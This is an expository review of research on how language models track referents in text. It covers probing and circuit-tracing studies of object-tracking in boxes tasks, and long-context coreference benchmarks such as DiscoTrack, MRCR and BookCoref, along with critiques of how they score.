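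They trained probes on the vector at the final "the". Counting only objects that the text mentions, CodeLlama's probes gave these results:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each object is in the box that the text asks about | near 90% | about 50% |
| Which box each object is in, if any | under 30% | about 12% |

Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. The last vector therefore contains information about the objects in the text and the contents of one box, but little about what each of the other boxes contains. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. The larger Llama gave similar results.

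The probes found the box's earlier contents and its final contents in about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations on that box in parallel. If it worked through them in order, a few layers at a time, the earlier contents should appear in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones.

CodeLlama processes a sentence that puts an object in a box much like one that states at the start that the object is there. Circuit tracing showed that the model links the object to the box with mostly different attention heads in the two cases, but it passes on the object's position in the same form and fetches the object's name with many of the same heads.

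CodeLlama handles removal differently. The researchers compared how highly it ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence in which the object was removed. That sentence lowered the object's rank relative to the other objects, even when the question was about a different box. The researchers suspected that the model marks removed objects with a tag, and trained another set of probes to find it. The probes detected the removal at both the object's name and the box's number.

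When the researchers erased the tag at the object's name in an early layer, the model again listed the removed object. Erasing the information at the box number had no such effect. The model therefore has information about which box lost the object, but the tag it uses applies to the object wherever it is. When an object moves to another box, the model tags it as removed from the old box and links it to the new one.

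### The errors that the tag predicted

The original boxes task couldn't reveal this flaw, because each object appears in only one box. Suppressing the jar everywhere gives the right answer if there is only one jar. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 items for each of three situations where it would give the wrong one:

| Situation | Example | Object wrongly left out, 13B | Object wrongly left out, 70B |
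|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back after removal | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The pill gives the clearest result, because removing one pill shouldn't affect another. The tag seems to belong to the word "pill" rather than to a particular pill. This resembles the problem that Zhu and Frank reported with John's dog and Mark's dog, though they studied different models and a different task. The hat result is less clear, because a person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't hold it might assume that the writer had the wrong box in mind, and leave the hat out of Box 3 too.

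The researchers then erased the tag in the items where the models had left the object out:

| Situation | Object restored, 13B | Object restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 73% | 74% |
| Object put back after removal | 24% | 50% |

These repairs are strong evidence that the tag caused many of the errors, although the figures are for whichever layer worked best. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama least when the text described the object being put back, probably because the model also has to track that the "put" came after the "remove". The larger model's 50 percent in that row means little, because that model made the mistake in only about 3 of the 300 items.

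The larger model's near-perfect handling of objects that return also shows that it doesn't rely only on a tag that suppresses a word everywhere to handle removal. Somehow a later "put" overrides the tag. Tang and colleagues found signs of box-specific removal in several models, but it seemed too weak to overcome the general tag, and they couldn't trace a complete circuit for it.

### Does retrieval on demand count as tracking?

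The evidence that models keep no running record is weaker than the evidence about the tag. The probe for all the boxes could succeed only if a single vector encoded every object's location. But a model might store the contents of Box 1 at one word and those of Box 2 at another. Attention heads can read the vectors at every earlier word, so the model doesn't have to combine everything in the vector at the last word.

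Tang and colleagues partly checked this by training probes on the vector at the box number in each operation, to see whether it held the box's contents up to that point. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were correct. At the final "the", the figures were 63 and 57 percent. Probes at the box numbers also did poorly in the larger model, with 51 and 15 percent. This is evidence against the models keeping a running record of each box's contents at the box numbers.

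However, the check covered only the last layer. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, the labels linking a character to a drink were at the drink in layers 33 to 38 of 80. The probes could have missed a record in the middle layers, or one split between an object's name and its box number. They were also run without solved examples. In that setting, even the larger model was right only 29 percent of the time after one change to the box, compared with 91 percent when it was given two solved examples. A model that does the task poorly may have no record to find. Repeating the probes in the middle layers, with solved examples, would be a fairer test.

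Even if the conclusion holds, it is debatable whether such a model fails to track referents. Karttunen's machine and Heim's reader both update their files as each sentence comes in. By that standard, a model that works out what Box 1 holds only when asked isn't tracking it. Tang and colleagues describe this as solving a sequential task with a non-sequential strategy. A running record would also have a practical advantage, since the model could retrieve the contents of any box without reconstructing them from a long series of operations.

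This arguably counts as tracking, because a reader can keep referents apart without summarizing them in advance. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model processes a story with no information about which questions will follow, so it makes sense to store labelled facts where they occur and combine them later. Some of the tracking also happens as the model processes the text, because it attaches the labels and removal tags before any question arrives. These models resemble a historian who keeps notes in the order they came in, marks them in the margins, and looks up the relevant ones when asked, rather than Zeevat's historians with their card files.

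The timing seems less important than whether the model retrieves facts about the right referent. The binding experiments show tracking by that standard, because changing the label on one person or object changes the answer accordingly. CodeLlama's handling of the two pills falls short regardless of timing, because the model can't remove one pill without affecting the other.

Transformers can also learn to keep a fuller record of the current state. Tang and colleagues cite work in which other researchers read the state of the board from models trained on moves in the board game Othello. Tang's team suspects that their own models have less need for such a record because the text names every object, so the models can always retrieve the answer from it. Empty boxes are an exception because no earlier word names their contents, and many of CodeLlama's mistakes were failures to report that a box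 was empty.

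## Does tracking hold up over long texts?

The strongest language models can now pick out one passage among eight very similar ones in a text of up to a million tokens. There is much less evidence on whether they can follow a character through a novel. LAMBADA can't test this, because a novel is over a thousand times longer than its passages, which average 75 tokens. That counted as broad context in 2016.

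### Finding a mention and following a character

If a novel gives a hotel room number and a reader has to supply it 300 pages later, the reader only needs to find one sentence. The needle-in-a-haystack test measures this ability by placing a known sentence, the needle, in a long text and asking the model about it. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) says most current models score above 98 percent.

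Following Elizabeth Bennet through *Pride and Prejudice* is a different task, because the reader has to connect many names and pronouns to the right woman, and no single sentence shows whom they all refer to. Her family calls her Lizzy, some acquaintances call her Eliza, and she ends the book as Mrs. Darcy. "Miss Bennet" usually means her elder sister Jane, but it can mean Elizabeth when Jane is absent.

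Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, labelled every reference to a character in three French novels averaging about 95,000 tokens. They measured how far back a reader has to go to find the previous mention of the same character, counting the distance in mentions. The novels mention some character about once every seven tokens, which gives a rough conversion:

| Expression | Share of mentions | Distance that covers 95% of cases |
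|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 75% | 7 mentions (about 50 tokens) |
| Names and descriptions | 25% | 270 mentions (about 1,900 tokens) |

For the most distant 1 percent of names and descriptions, the gap is over 1,700 mentions, or some 12,000 tokens.

For most pronouns, then, the previous mention of the referent is less than a LAMBADA passage away. Long-range tracking matters mainly when a name or description refers to someone who hasn't been mentioned for a while. A test that gives every mention equal weight will mostly measure short-range tracking, even if the text is a whole novel.

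This may also partly explain why good word prediction is weak evidence of long-range tracking. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) cites studies that found a large gap between how well models predict long texts and how well they perform tasks that depend on those texts.

### Counting mentions and matching pairs

*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tests several kinds of discourse understanding in 12 languages. Its three questions about referents cover eight of them: English, Czech, French, German, Polish, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The texts come from CorefUD, a collection of documents in which people have labelled coreference. Documents in GUM, an English part of the collection, average about 1,000 words.

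The first question asks which referent the text mentions most often. The second asks how many times the text mentions a particular referent. In "Kim said she liked to take photos of herself with her cat," the right answer for Kim is four, because pronouns count as mentions. The third marks two expressions and asks whether they refer to the same thing. To make this question hard, the researchers ran a coreference program on the texts and used the wrong matches it rated most plausible.

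They tested five models: mT0-XL, Qwen 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, Aya Expanse with 8 billion, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. The two OpenAI models generally did best. These are their scores when the prompt included solved examples:

| Question | GPT-4o mini, English | GPT-5, English | GPT-4o mini, eight languages | GPT-5, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-mentioned referent | 35.0% | 32.9% | 41.5% | 36.0% |
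| Number of mentions | 11.6% | 11.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Same referent or not | 81.6% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 73.2% |

Two people answered 30 items for each English task and did better than every model on every task, though they never got a perfect score. With so few items, the size of each gap is uncertain.

The poor counting scores are weak evidence that the models lost track of referents. The right answers range evenly from 1 to 20, so guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. Without solved examples, the root-mean-square error in English, a measure that weights large misses heavily, was 7.5 for GPT-4o mini and 8.3 for GPT-5, both worse than the error of about 5.8 from answering "10" every time. A likely reason for these large errors is that the prompt printed in the paper asks only how many times the text mentions Kim, without saying that pronouns count. A model that tracked Kim perfectly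 could reasonably answer "one". Even with clear instructions, a model could identify every mention and then add them up wrongly.

The question about the most-mentioned referent has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a model may count only names. The published average for GPT-5 without solved examples, 34.5 percent, is also too low because it leaves out the Spanish score but still divides by eight. Including Spanish raises the average to 41.6 percent, above GPT-4o mini's 38.7 percent.

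The question about pairs is the best of the three for testing coreference because it requires no counting. GPT-4o mini's 81.6 percent in English is well above the 50 percent that guessing would give. The French results are harder to interpret. Aya scored 93.8 percent in French both with and without examples, but close to 50 percent in several other languages, so nearly all the French pairs probably have the same answer. GPT-5 scored 19.6 percent in French without examples and 75.8 percent with them. A few examples can't have taught it to track referents, so it had probably misunderstood what the French annotators counted as the same referent.

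Bu and colleagues don't break down these scores by distance between mentions or number of similar referents. Their separate English task tests bridging, the kind of inference that leads a reader from "focused" and "shutter" to a camera. Given a phrase such as "the following month", the model has to find the earlier phrase it depends on, such as "February 1860". When given solved examples, GPT-5 got 39 percent right, roughly half the human score.

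Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, combined 52 datasets into a broader test of discourse understanding, but none of its five tasks is coreference. Two of them bear on reference indirectly. In one, a model must work out the order of two events in a news article, including events that are far apart in the text. In the other, it must put shuffled sentences in order, where one useful clue is that "a dog" should come before "the dog". The reasoning models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were good at arithmetic with dates but struggled to connect distant parts of a text. They were worse at ordering events than smaller systems trained for the task. A model can identify both events correctly and still get their order wrong, so these errors are better evidence of weak inference than of lost referents.

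### Eight poems about tapirs

Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) is a harder version of the needle test. *HELM Long Context* (2025), a set of evaluations from the Stanford research center CRFM, describes it. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs. Several of the requests are identical, but each gets a different reply. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the replies, for instance the second poem about tapirs.

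*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar example, where the model must write out "the 1st formal letter about planning" with a random string in front of it. The conversation contains 2, 4 or 8 look-alikes, and the model is scored on how similar its output is to the right text. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of long-text tests, uses the version with eight look-alikes in place of some tasks from RULER, an older benchmark, because the leading models had become too good at those tasks.

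Scores on the version with eight look-alikes rose very quickly during 2026. The first three rows come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March blog post, and the last two from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
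| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

In the right-hand column, the OpenAI models' scores are for texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, while the other two scores are for texts of 1 million. Comparisons between companies are therefore approximate, but the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra was measured over the same range of lengths.

Despite its name, the test involves little of what linguists call coreference. "The second poem about tapirs" does refer to something earlier in the text, and the model has to distinguish that poem from seven others. But the text never uses a pronoun or a different name for the poem, and later messages don't add facts about it. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can find the right one of several similar things, which is closer to retrieving a single detail, such as the hotel room number, than to following a character, such as Elizabeth Bennet, through a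 novel.

Low scores probably don't come from weak inference, since the model has almost nothing to infer. It may have chosen the wrong poem or copied the right one badly, and an average similarity score doesn't separate these errors. GPT-6 Astra scored too high to have made many errors of either kind, although OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. The model may have listed the poems in its written reasoning before it answered, which would make the task easier than keeping them apart without notes.

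### Characters across a whole book

*BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) tested coreference over the whole of *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, which average about 76,000 tokens. Two mentions of the same character are on average 35,000 tokens apart in these books. The average is 480 in LitBank, the usual test for long documents, which uses only the first 2,000 tokens of each novel.

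The systems in the test are specialised coreference programs, not chatbots. Each has to find every mention of a character and group together those that refer to the same one. Martinelli and colleagues first trained three of them on 50 other books that a program had labelled automatically. They then tested each system on the whole books and on the same books cut into separate pieces of up to 1,500 tokens. The scores run from 0 to 100:

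| System | 1,500-token pieces | Whole books |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| Dual cache | 77.3 | 52.5 |
| Longdoc | 77.1 | 67.0 |

All three did worse on whole books, even though the words were the same. This may be partly because they were also trained on pieces of at most 1,500 tokens, which contained no links between more distant mentions. Longdoc, which Toshniwal helped to develop, declined the least. It works somewhat like Heim's reader with a file, going through the text in order and adding each mention to an existing group or a new one. It also learns to drop referents that it no longer needs.

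The method of scoring exaggerates the difference. The score is the average of three measures, which look at coreference in terms of links, mentions and whole referents. Suppose a book has ten chapters and mentions its only character ten times in each. A system groups the mentions correctly within every chapter but never realizes that the ten groups are the same person. It has missed only 9 of the 99 links needed to join all the mentions, yet its score falls from 100 to 39:

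| Measure | Chapters scored separately | Whole book |
|---|---|---|
| Links (MUC) | 100 | 95 |
| Mentions (B³) | 100 | 18 |
| Whole referents (CEAF) | 100 | 3 |
| Average | 100 | 39 |

The real results have a similar pattern. Before the extra training, Maverick scored 81 for links, 36 for mentions and 6 for whole referents on the full books. When Martinelli and colleagues scored the systems' whole-book answers one piece at a time, the three scores differed less.

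The system in this example loses a referent because it fails to connect mentions of one character across chapters. But it would get exactly the same whole-book scores if the book had ten characters with ten mentions each and the system treated them all as one person. Each of the three measures combines recall, which falls when a system splits a character, with precision, which falls when it merges several. Publishing recall and precision separately for whole books would show which error is more common.

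When two people labelled the same 5,000-token samples from the French novels Bourgois and Poibeau used, their labels scored 86.4 against each other, so 100 is not a realistic target. Much of the disagreement concerned long chains of mentions and ambiguous cases such as groups of people.

### Language models in a coreference competition

Large language models are awkward to test this way because they usually have to write out the whole text again with labels added. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report on a competition in which four of the ten systems did this. It covered 19 languages and included long extracts from novels. The main score is the same average of three measures:

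| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipe ensemble | seven copies of a specialised program | 77.1 |
| LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, trained for the task | 74.3 |
| UWB | mainly the same Gemma model, trained for the task | 73.8 |
| Competition baseline | an older specialised program | 54.5 |
| Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, given examples but no training | 46.2 |

The best language model trailed the best specialised program by 13 points in the previous competition and by less than 3 points in this one.

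Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than a baseline whose design was several years old, but this doesn't mean that it lost track of referents more often, because a system can't link a mention it overlooks. Averaged over the datasets, Haiku 4.5 found only 54 percent of the mentions, whereas the best systems found over 80 percent. Some of the mentions it missed were pronouns that languages such as Spanish leave out but that the competition's rules require systems to mark. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models also scored low on standard tests, even though they often seemed to have resolved the references correctly when researchers read their answers. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and none of the entries used a leading model from 2026.

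Novák and colleagues also looked at how the systems handled referents whose mentions are spread over a long stretch of text. They define a referent's range as the number of words between its first and last mention. They sorted the documents by the 95th percentile of their referents' ranges. CorPipe and LatticeNLP did about as well on the documents with the longest ranges as on the others, while UWB's score fell by roughly 15 points.

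Since LatticeNLP and UWB mainly used the same Gemma model, the drop is probably due more to training and to how they fed it the text. LatticeNLP gave the model six sentences at a time and carried its earlier labels forward. UWB usually gave it the whole document, but used overlapping sections for several datasets with long texts.

LatticeNLP's stable score is only weak evidence that it tracked characters over long distances. In the two datasets with the longest ranges, one French and one Dutch, the referents in LatticeNLP's and CorPipe's output had much shorter ranges than the real ones. Both systems had apparently split the mentions of long-running characters into shorter groups. They could still score well because most mentions are close to the previous one. In the French texts, UWB's range was too long, at 9,370 words instead of 4,435, probably because it had joined mentions of different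 people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the correct range in both datasets, despite its low overall score.

The researchers tried to design a score for long-range referents alone but gave up. If a system missed only the last few mentions of a character, its version of that character could fall just below the cut-off for "long", and the score would treat the character as missing.

### Distance and competing referents

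Longer texts usually have more distance between mentions and more characters, and either could explain a lower score. BookCoref's comparison of whole books with 1,500-token pieces doesn't separate these effects. A whole book in the test has about 22 characters, and most of the pieces presumably have far fewer.

MRCR is better for this purpose because researchers can vary the length while keeping the number of look-alikes the same. With eight look-alikes, doubling the range of lengths lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 17.7 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 3.7. This is good evidence that length makes the task harder for at least some recent models, and that the effect has shrunk. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI systems, found that 18 models available in 2025 also became less reliable as the input grew.

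But a longer conversation doesn't necessarily put the right poem further from the question, since the poem could be near the end even in a conversation of a million tokens. A longer conversation also contains more requests of other kinds, some of which may be similar enough to cause confusion. To measure the effect of distance, a researcher would keep the conversation the same length and vary how far the right poem is from the question.

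There is less evidence on how the number of competing referents affects tracking. OpenAI's announcement gives scores only for eight look-alikes, so it can't show whether two would be easier. In short texts, models are less reliable at finding an item by its position when the list is long, although Drożdż and Heilbron's two largest models had no trouble with extra objects in their stories. Neither result covers similar referents that are 50,000 tokens apart.

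The BookCoref results suggest that length isn't the only difficulty in novels. *Animal Farm* is shorter than *Siddhartha*, but every system did worse on it, both before and after the extra training. Longdoc, for example, scored 67.5 on *Animal Farm* and 74.0 on *Siddhartha* after training. The cause could be the number of characters, or that most of them are animals, which the systems may not have learned to treat as characters. Three books are too few to determine the cause.

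A researcher could separate these causes by editing a novel. Changing a minor character's name from "Kitty" to "Lizzie" throughout *Pride and Prejudice* would create a competitor for Elizabeth while keeping the book the same length. Adding chapters about the weather would increase the distance between mentions without adding a competitor.

A test using novels would also need to distinguish losing track of referents from weak inference. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a suitable design. Its questions require one to four steps of reasoning about extracts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from 83 novels. If accuracy on the one-step questions falls as the extracts get longer, the model is probably failing to find or connect mentions. Weak reasoning is the more likely cause if only the four-step questions become harder.
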